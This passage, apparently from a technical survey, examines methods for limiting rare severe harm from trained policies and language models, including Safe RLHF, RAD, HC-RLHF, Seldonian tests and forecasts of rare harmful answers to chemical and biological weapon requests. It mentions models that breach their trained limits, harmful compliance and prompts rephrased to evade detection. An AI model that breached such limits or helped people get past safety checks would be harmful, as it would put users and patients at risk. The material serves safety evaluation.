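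Most of the main results are based on three training runs, and each estimate of the tail is based on ten episodes. The study counts simulated violations without recording injuries or severity, so a light touch on a hazard's edge counts as much per step as a collision would. A measure of the worst tenth of outcomes is also of little use for estimating the risk of a death that occurs in one patient in a thousand. The study is useful to a health service mainly as a warning that a trained policy may break a limit that was included in its training objective.

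### SteinGate counts overruns

Two methods from the summer of 2026 are presented as sensitive to the tail without estimating it directly. The first, *SteinGate*, from July, divides each episode's total cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. With a budget of 25, an episode with a total cost of 26 and one with a total cost of 900 both count as 1.

The designers then describe what safe behaviour would look like: the share of episodes with no cost, the share that exceed the budget, and the spread of costs in between. After each batch, the program computes

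U = (risk under the safe description) + λ × (distance of the batch from that description).

The distance grows when the batch has too few cost-free episodes, too many overruns, or an unusual spread of costs below the budget. If U is within a set threshold, the next update only raises reward; otherwise, it only reduces cost. So λ here sets how cautious the test is and does not trade cost against reward.

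This is much closer to a chance constraint than to a limit on the average of the worst outcomes, and it has the same weaknesses as a chance constraint. The paper calls U a certificate and proves that, under stated conditions on the size of λ and of each update, the risk stays within its limit with high probability. But in one experiment the batches contained only 8 to 32 costs. If 5% of episodes exceed the budget, a batch of eight contains no overrun about two thirds of the time. If a harm affects one person in a thousand, a batch of 32 contains no case 97% of the time.

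The results are good on the quantity the method measures. The table covers six runs and gives the share of episodes that stayed within the budget during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes. EVO fits a statistical model to the extreme costs, and Simmer keeps the remaining budget in the state.

| Task | CPO | EVO | Simmer | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 85.8%, 12.3 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
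| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 91.5%, 40.8 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 69.8%, 15.6 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 97.7%, 14.5 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate matched EVO's safety on the two goal tasks with roughly three to four times the return. On PointGoal1, where Tetteh and Fleming could not control the tail at all, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within the budget. But the other 1.3% could each have had a cost as high as 1,000, in which case the worst tenth of episodes would average about 150. SteinGate also trained for ten million steps instead of one million, and its return was well below the 25 that less safe policies had reached. Longer training may well make the tail manageable at a lower return, but the share of episodes within the budget is not enough to settle that.

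### BCPPO penalises disagreement

Hou and colleagues say their August method, BCPPO, is further from a tail measure. It trains five cost critics on randomly thinned versions of the same data and adds a penalty where their predictions differ. A formula for pricing financial options sets the size of the penalty, but with the paper's settings the penalty is about 0.0145 times the standard deviation of the five predictions, before a further weight.

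The penalty depends on how much the critics' estimates of the average cost differ, whereas CVaR depends on how cost varies between patients. Suppose ample records show that a drug kills one patient in a thousand. All five critics would estimate an expected harm of 0.1, so the penalty would be close to zero despite the deaths. A harmless new drug with few records could receive a much larger penalty. The penalty also has no effect when λ is zero, and on the Ant task λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates.

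Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, with five runs of each. They used an artificial cost that combines a small penalty for large movements with an occasional spike. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of the 30 comparisons, and better on one but worse on the other in the remaining 17. The 95% intervals favour BCPPO on both measures in only three comparisons.

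A comparison with CPPO, which gives extra weight to the highest-cost sampled episodes, is more relevant to a tail limit. CPPO had the lower tail cost on three tasks and BCPPO on the other two, but BCPPO had the higher return on all five. Each policy ran for only 20 test episodes, so "tail cost" here is the cost of the single worst episode. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects, so the results are hard to attribute to it.

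Disagreement among the critics may still help detect missing data. The researchers deleted one region of the training data and retrained the critics. Disagreement then identified that region better than when they had deleted the same amount of data elsewhere. A health service could use such a signal to find patients unlike those in its records and refer them to a doctor.

### Safe RLHF and the mean of a harm score

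The same choice among limits arises for language models, except that harm is measured for each answer instead of each course of treatment. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier extension, Safe RLHF, that trains a second model to score how harmful an answer is. The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average harm score under a limit, which is enforced by a multiplier, as in the robot tasks.

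The harm score is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones, so safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose the limit on the average is −10. A model meets it if 90% of its answers score −20 and the other 10% score 80. If the model makes its safe answers blander, so that they score −30, the harmful ones can rise to 170 without breaking the limit. When a cost is never negative, a limit on its mean also caps the probability of severe harm, but this score has no such cap. Designers could restore it by counting negative scores as zero before averaging.

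Pandit and colleagues also find faults in the score. Because it learns partly from comparisons, it has to rank one of two harmless answers as more harmful, which can push that answer's score above zero. Five answers to a question yield ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Particular words can also affect the score. A reply that refused to help someone obtain data from government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" was marked unsafe. Pandit and colleagues instead use a score between 0 and 1 and a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit. This removes negative scores but still limits the mean.

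The multiplier λ is easier to find in RLHF than in the drug example, where expected harm jumped from one extreme to the other at λ = 5. RLHF also penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, with a weight β. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that, with this penalty, expected harm falls smoothly as λ rises, at a rate equal to the average variance of the harm score among answers to the same prompt, divided by β. A simple search can therefore find the right λ. If the same penalty applied in the drug example, with equal starting shares and β = 1, a λ of about 7.7 would give the risky drug to a quarter of patients.

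### RAD and the comparison of whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (March 2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues replaced the limit on mean harm with a comparison of whole distributions, which they call RAD. Ideally, the new model's harm scores would be no higher than the original model's at any quantile, so its best, median and worst answers would all be at least as safe as before. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, would protect against a worse tail.

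RAD's actual constraint is weaker. Let Q₀(q) be the original model's harm score at quantile q, Q(q) the new model's score there, and w(q) a weight. RAD requires

∫ w(q) · (Q₀(q) − Q(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ,

with κ = 10 in the experiments. The superscript + turns negative differences into zero, so the sum counts improvements and ignores every quantile that got worse.

The worst answers can therefore become much worse while the model still meets the constraint. Suppose 90% of the original model's answers score 0 and 10% score 10, while 90% of the new model's answers score −20 and 10% score 1,000. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is enough to meet the constraint. Yet the average of the worst tenth rises from 10 to 1,000, and the overall mean rises from 1 to 82. Any model whose mean score is at least 10 below the original's satisfies the equal-weight constraint, but a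 model can also satisfy it without lowering the mean by that much. As written, the constraint is therefore looser than the mean limit it replaces.

Even with all the weight on the worst tenth, the constraint can hold while part of that tenth gets much worse. If half of it improves from 10 to −20 and the other half worsens from 10 to 1,000, the weighted improvement is 15 and the constraint is still met. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the deteriorations to vanish, and that these typically approach zero by the end of training. The constraint does not make that happen, because once a quantile is worse than in the original model, a small change in it leaves the sum unchanged. Apart from the effect of a slight smoothing in the calculation, the constraint therefore does not push training to correct it. Designers who want dominance should put an upper limit on the deteriorations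 instead.

In the experiments, the deteriorations did not dominate. The researchers trained a model with three billion parameters three times for each of seven choices of weights. The table gives the share of answers judged safe, then results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. On HarmBench, another language model judged which of two answers was less harmful.

| Training | Answers judged safe | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins, ties, losses |
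|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 11.5%, 20.4%, 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| RAD, around one high quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6%, 28.6%, 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2%, 37.0%, 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7%, 49.7%, 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4%, 48.9%, 20.7% |
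| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |

Five of the seven versions gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper claims a consistent improvement. The harm model that guided the training also judged these answers, so the test would miss any kind of harm the model had never learned to recognise. HarmBench is the better test because its judge was independent, and five versions also won more often than they lost on it.

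The version weighted towards the worst tenth gave worst answers that were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, by the learned score, but its average answer was slightly more harmful and the reward model rated its answers as less helpful. Many designers would accept this trade if the high scores represented serious injuries. But a learned score can only rank answers by how harmful they look, and nobody in these experiments checked what users did with the answers.

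RAD also pools the prompts, so improvements for other users can satisfy the constraint while the answers to people in a mental-health crisis get worse. Protecting that group requires a separate limit, as with the patients in Policy 4.

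## Checking that a limit on rare severe harm is met

A trained policy can break its limit, so someone has to check it on data that were not used in training. The result involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the chance that a patient comes to harm under the policy. The other is the confidence that this chance is below the limit, which the check can't establish with certainty because a finite sample might mislead. In the sentence "we are 95% confident that at most 0.1% of patients will die", 0.1% is the limit on the chance of death and 95% is the confidence that the policy meets it.

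### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the second probability part of the training algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Asimov's novel *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − η.

D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm a produces from them, and g(a(D)) is the amount by which that policy exceeds the limit. The original notation for η is δ, which chance constraints use for the permitted probability of harm. Only the data are random. If a thousand health services each collected their own records and ran the algorithm with η = 5%, at most about 50 should end up with a policy that breaks the limit.

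The algorithm has three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts. One of the group's algorithms puts 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
2. Candidate selection uses the first part to find a policy that promises a high reward and also seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. The safety test uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with confidence 1 − η. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the service can keep its old policy.

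The split matters because a search through thousands of policies will find some that look safe only by luck, and that luck does not carry over to data the search did not use. The second part of the data gives this protection only once. If a policy fails and the designers adjust it and test it again on the same data, they have started to search that data too. Using fresh data for every attempt does not fully solve this, because if twenty unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

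The guarantee also counts "No Solution Found" as a success. If every available policy is unsafe, an algorithm could return one of them in 5% of runs and still meet the guarantee, even though every policy it returned broke the limit. The probability that a policy which has passed is safe can therefore be lower than 95%, and it depends partly on how many good candidates there were.

### The diabetes experiment

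Thomas and colleagues tried the method on insulin doses for simulated type 1 diabetes. Before each meal the person injects

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + (grams of carbohydrate) / CR,

and the policy consists of the choice of CF and CR. If CR is too small, the dose is too large and blood sugar can fall dangerously low.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail an earlier version that simulates one adult. Each day, the doctor's starting policy draws CR at random between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The algorithm can switch to any of 27 narrower ranges, but only with 95% confidence that the average penalty for low blood sugar will not get worse. Because there are so few candidates, this version divides the 5% chance of error among 28 bounds instead of splitting the data. There is one bound for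 each candidate and one for the starting policy, and dividing the 5% lets all of them hold together with 95% confidence.

In the 2019 results, from 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never switched to a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the starting policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm, which picked the policy with the best estimated reward, often made low blood sugar more common even though its reward penalised it. The guarantee caused some delay. In the 2017 version, the standard algorithm was already safe in about 95% of trials with 75 days of data, while the Seldonian one began to return new policies frequently at 100 to 150 days.

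These results are good evidence for the claim they test, but the limit applied to an average over days, relative to the doctor's policy, and low blood sugar is common enough to measure within months. Checking a limit on deaths that affect one patient in a thousand is much harder.

### What the 95% does not cover

Policies that pass a test of E[C] ≤ 0.1 with 95% confidence can differ widely in how many people they harm. Policy 1 leaves 90% of people unharmed, Policy 2 leaves 99.9% unharmed, and a third policy could do a harm of 0.1 to everybody. All three meet the limit, and the 95% confidence level is the same for each.

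The probability of a severe harm is the average of a score that is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so designers can use the same test for a limit on that probability, such as 0.1%. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2017 that their method can use a fixed level instead of a comparison with the old policy. The test then covers both probabilities, but designers still need to set a separate number for each.

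The remaining 5% also differs from a patient's risk of death because all 100,000 patients share it. If an unsafe policy passes the test by chance, they all receive it. This makes η similar to the risk of a wrong entry in Policy 5's dosing table, and a service concerned about shared failures has reason to set η well below 5%.

### The same test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which limits the average of a learned harm score. During training, HC-RLHF keeps the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation under the limit, to leave a margin. It then scores the model's answers to held-out prompts and releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average harm score is under the limit.

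In 30 trials with η = 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%, which is just enough to support the 10% claim. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show that the test can catch a bad model. In a second experiment, with 4,000 prompts held out for the test, Chittepu and colleagues tried five limits of varying strictness. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met the three loosest, but each result comes from a single trial.

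The guarantee covers only the average of the learned score, so it has the same gaps as Safe RLHF's limit. It also assumes that people's prompts after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common, or users may rephrase them to evade detection.

The statistical test has a flaw that matters more for rare harm. HC-RLHF and the diabetes algorithm both use Student's t-test, whose upper bound from m cases is

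average + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where t depends on m and on the confidence required. If nobody in the sample was harmed, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, and so is the bound. Ten clean cases would appear to prove that a drug never kills. Under Policy 2, a test on 1,000 patients contains no deaths 37% of the time, and the t-test would then put the upper bound on the risk at zero.

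Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". The stricter alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each score lies in a known range. For scores between 0 and 1, it adds √(ln(1/η)/(2m)) to the average. This is safe but requires a lot of data. In one of the group's regression examples, the algorithm needed about 500,000 data points with Hoeffding's inequality before it returned a solution more often than not, compared with about 1,500 with the t-test. To confirm a 0.1% limit on deaths with Hoeffding's inequality, a service would need data on 1.5 million patients, none of whom died.

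### How many clean cases a limit needs

For a harm that either happens or does not, a direct calculation needs far fewer cases. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A risk above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one harm with a probability of about 95% or more, so the 95% upper bound after n cases without harm is about 3/n.

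| Limit on the risk | Clean cases needed | People needed to check a 1% subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 million |

The last column assumes that people enter the test at random, so only one in a hundred belongs to the subgroup. If the service can recognise the members, as in Policy 4, it can recruit them directly and needs only the number in the middle column. Testing many groups requires larger samples. With 20 groups at 95% confidence each, one unsafe group could easily pass by chance. Keeping the total chance of a false pass at 5% means using a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n, which doubles the sample needed for each group.

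Each case must be observed for the full period the limit covers. For a yearly limit, 3,000 patients observed for one month are not 3,000 cases, especially if the drug's toxicity builds up slowly. A service also gains no extra evidence by counting decisions instead of people. The per-decision cap of 5 in 10 million, derived earlier from a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, needs 6 million decisions without severe harm. At 200 decisions per person per year, that is 30,000 people observed for a year, as in the table.

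A test that allows no deaths also rejects many policies that meet the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and the true risk is 0.05%, only 22% of tests on 3,000 patients will have no deaths. The designers can allow some deaths if they use a larger sample, such as 4,700 patients with at most one death or 10,500 with at most five. The 10,500-patient test passes the same policy 57% of the time. The designers have to choose the test beforehand, because enlarging the sample until the policy passes would make the stated 95% confidence wrong.

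All these figures are valid only if the cases are independent. Under Policy 5, a clean year for 100,000 patients shows that this year's dosing table was sound, but it provides only one observation for estimating how often the service produces a faulty table. Confirming a 0.1% limit on that fault by counting would take 3,000 tables. Limits on shared failures therefore need other evidence, such as how the service checks each entry and how often its checks catch planted errors.

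### Estimating the average of the worst outcomes

An estimate of CVaR at α = 10% from 100 episodes, as in Tetteh and Fleming's robot tests, is the average of the ten worst results. If the worst had been 1,000 instead of 200, the estimate would rise by 80, more than three times their limit of 25. An accident with a 1% chance of happening in each episode will be missing from 37% of such tests.

The title *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* belongs to a 2025 paper that shows how little ten numbers can guarantee. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) uses a standard inequality on how far the recorded distribution of costs can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the true share of episodes above any level of cost exceeds the recorded share by at most

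ε = √( ln 20 / (2n) ).

For 100 episodes, ε is 12%. The worst tenth of true outcomes could then all be as bad as possible, so the bound is the maximum possible value. The bound is useless whenever α is no larger than ε. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which uses the same inequality, notes that ε shrinks as 1/√n. A tail one tenth as wide therefore needs a hundred times as many episodes before the bound is useful: about 150 at α = 10%, 15,000 at 1% and 1.5 million at 0.1%.

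*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that does better in narrow tails. For costs between 0 and 1, with confidence 1 − 2η and L = ln(1/η), the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by at most

max{ √(12 · CVaR · L / (5αn)), 3L/(αn) } + CVaR · { √(L/(2αn)) + L/(3αn) }.

The number of episodes n appears in the formula only as part of αn, the number of episodes in the tail, so a tail one tenth as wide needs ten times as many episodes for the same margin. The table applies the formula to 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, with a true CVaR of 0.5.

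| α | Episodes in the tail | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 10 | above 1, so no information |

If death is the only harm and its probability p is below α, the service doesn't need these bounds, because CVaR is 100p/α. With α = 1%, 3,000 cases without a death cap p at 0.1% and therefore cap CVaR at 10.

### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

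Few services can wait for 3 million cases to pass without severe harm, so designers look for methods that get more evidence from each case. Each of these methods replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

If the designers know which cases are dangerous, they can simulate those cases more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a fatal reaction happens only to patients whose kidneys fail during an infection. These are 0.5% of all patients, and 20% of them die, so the overall risk is 0.1%. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 patients would contain about ten deaths, and its estimate of the risk would typically be off by about a third. If all 10,000 simulated patients come from the dangerous group, about 2,000 die. The designers then multiply the simulated death rate by 0.5% to estimate the overall risk, and the result is typically off by only 2%.

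That precision depends on the simulator being right about how such patients respond, on their making up 0.5% of the people the service treats, and on there being no danger elsewhere. If the other 99.5% of patients also have a 0.1% risk, for a reason nobody foresaw, the true risk is twice the estimate. Designers can guard against this by simulating some ordinary patients too. A death among them would carry a large weight after the correction, so an estimate that jumps because of one or two cases is a warning that the designers have looked in the wrong place. A change in the population shows up in the clinic's own records, for example as a rise from 0.5% to 1% in the share of patients with failing kidneys and an infection.

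Running a simulator more times does not correct errors in its distribution of harm. The 2025 bound on CVaR also applies to samples from a substitute distribution, such as a simulator's, if there is a known limit on how far that distribution is from the real one. It fails in the same way when that distance reaches α. For example, if the simulator's distribution may be wrong by one percentage point, the bound guarantees nothing about the worst 1% of real patients.

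Searching for failures without the correction can show that a harm is possible, but not that its probability is below a limit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous cases in a small test to a much larger deployment. A language model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still have a small probability of complying. They measure this probability, p, for every request in the test, so they have data even if the model never complies. They then convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above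 a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. For example, if each of a million requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one such answer is practically certain.

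A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look, but it is too coarse to confirm that a limit is met. If the forecast is 0.02%, the true risk could be 0.2%, twice a limit of 0.1%. Jones and colleagues also warn that a line fitted through ten points is sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test. Their largest extrapolation was a factor of a thousand, and they did not study requests that change after release.

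For patients, the method needs a measurement that shows how close each person came to harm. Blood sugar is one, because a service can record each patient's lowest value in a year and extrapolate to the level that causes a coma. The method doesn't work for a fatal allergic reaction with no milder form, because there is nothing to extrapolate from. Extrapolation also fails when the worst cases have a separate cause, such as a gene variant that none of the tested patients carried. Designers can look for such failures by fitting a line to data from 1,000 patients and checking it against the next 10,000. They should not rely on the forecast if the new extremes are worse than forecast, or if leaving out the worst patient changes it severalfold.

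### Using doctors' past decisions

Hospital records show what happened under decisions that doctors made. To estimate the harm under a new policy, an analyst can give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would. The weight for one patient is the product, over all visits, of

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability of the action under the doctors).

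The estimate therefore requires overlap, which means that doctors must sometimes have taken every action that the new policy might take. The number of usable records also falls quickly as the number of visits grows. Suppose the policy always picks one action at each visit, and doctors picked the same one half the time. Over twelve visits, only one record in 4,096 matches the policy at every visit, which leaves about 24 of 100,000 patients. Even if all 24 survived, the true risk of death could be above 11%. If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each visit, about 28,000 records would remain. Past records are therefore much more useful for checking small changes to current practice than for checking a new way of treating people.

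A simulator can make these estimates less noisy even if it is inaccurate. In the 2017 diabetes study, Thomas and colleagues used a model of a somewhat different patient to predict each day's result, then estimated only how far the real results differed from those predictions. Doses chosen using the model would have caused frequent low blood sugar, but its predictions still made the estimates more precise.

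Confounding is a more serious problem because it biases the estimate, and more records of the same kind only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Suppose half the patients are frail, and doctors notice this but do not record it. A drug kills 0.02% of robust patients and 0.5% of frail ones, and doctors give it to 90% of the robust and 10% of the frail. The records show a death rate of 0.068% among patients who took the drug, which is below a 0.1% limit. If a system with no data on frailty gave the drug to everyone, it would kill 0.26% of them.

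The records can still show signs of the problem. If one hospital gives the drug to nearly all such patients and has a higher death rate among them than more selective hospitals do, the doctors at the selective hospitals probably know something that the records omit. A better check is to assign the drug at random among patients for whom doctors have no preference. The diabetes experiment did not have this problem because each day's settings were chosen at random.

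Unrecorded harms also make the risk look lower than it is. If half of all deaths happen at home and never reach the hospital's files, the true risk is twice the recorded one, and checking a 0.1% limit takes 6,000 records without a death instead of 3,000. Patients who stop attending are a particular worry, since some stopped because they died. The service can compare its files with the national death register, or telephone a random sample of patients who dropped out.

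### What to monitor, and when to stop

All of these checks assume that tomorrow's patients resemble yesterday's, so the service has to keep checking after release. Deaths are the obvious thing to count, separately for each group that has its own limit, but they come late. The service should also track:

- near misses, such as very low blood sugar or a sudden fall in kidney function;
- the share of patients in each risk group, compared with the share in the test;
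- how often doctors override the system, and for which patients;
- how many patients have dropped out of sight, and how long deaths take to reach the files.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer seen so far from a language model, then extrapolating the trend to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. A clinic could do the same with its near misses.

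A stopping rule needs care because the service will look at the numbers many times. If it ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly compliant system would have a 46% chance of being stopped within a year. One solution is to compare two hypotheses continuously. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and the service wants to detect a rate of 0.3% quickly. After k deaths in Y patient-years of treatment, the evidence for the higher rate over the lower is

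3ᵏ · e^(−0.002Y),

and the service stops the system when this reaches 20. If the true rate is at or below the limit, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/20, however often anyone looks.

| Patient-years so far | Deaths that stop the system |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 21 |

At a true rate of 0.3%, the rule stops the system after about seven deaths, which takes just over a week with all 100,000 patients enrolled. But it would miss a rate of 0.15% about two times in three. A second rule aimed at 0.15% would detect that rate after about 42 deaths, which takes more than three months. Under both rules, the system keeps running until there is strong evidence that the policy is unsafe, even though passing the test before release required strong evidence that it was safe. A service that wants to keep requiring evidence of safety should also review the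 upper bound on the risk at fixed dates and withdraw the system if the bound is no longer under the limit.

Some events should stop the system without any calculation, such as one death that investigators trace to a wrong entry in the dosing table, since the same entry threatens every patient. Under Policy 5, counting deaths comes too late, which is another reason to limit how many patients depend on a new table. The table could go to 100 patients for longer than its errors would take to show, then to 1,000, and only then to all 100,000. A fatal entry would then kill 100 people instead of 100,000.

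Treatment must continue when the service stops the system, since withdrawing some drugs suddenly is dangerous. The service needs a fallback that it can start the same day, usually the doctors' earlier practice, and enough staff to run it. Correcting the fault creates a new policy. Cases without the harm under the old policy do not count towards testing the new one unless the change clearly could not affect that harm. A service that updates its system every month may therefore never collect enough evidence about any one version to confirm that it meets a limit on rare deaths.
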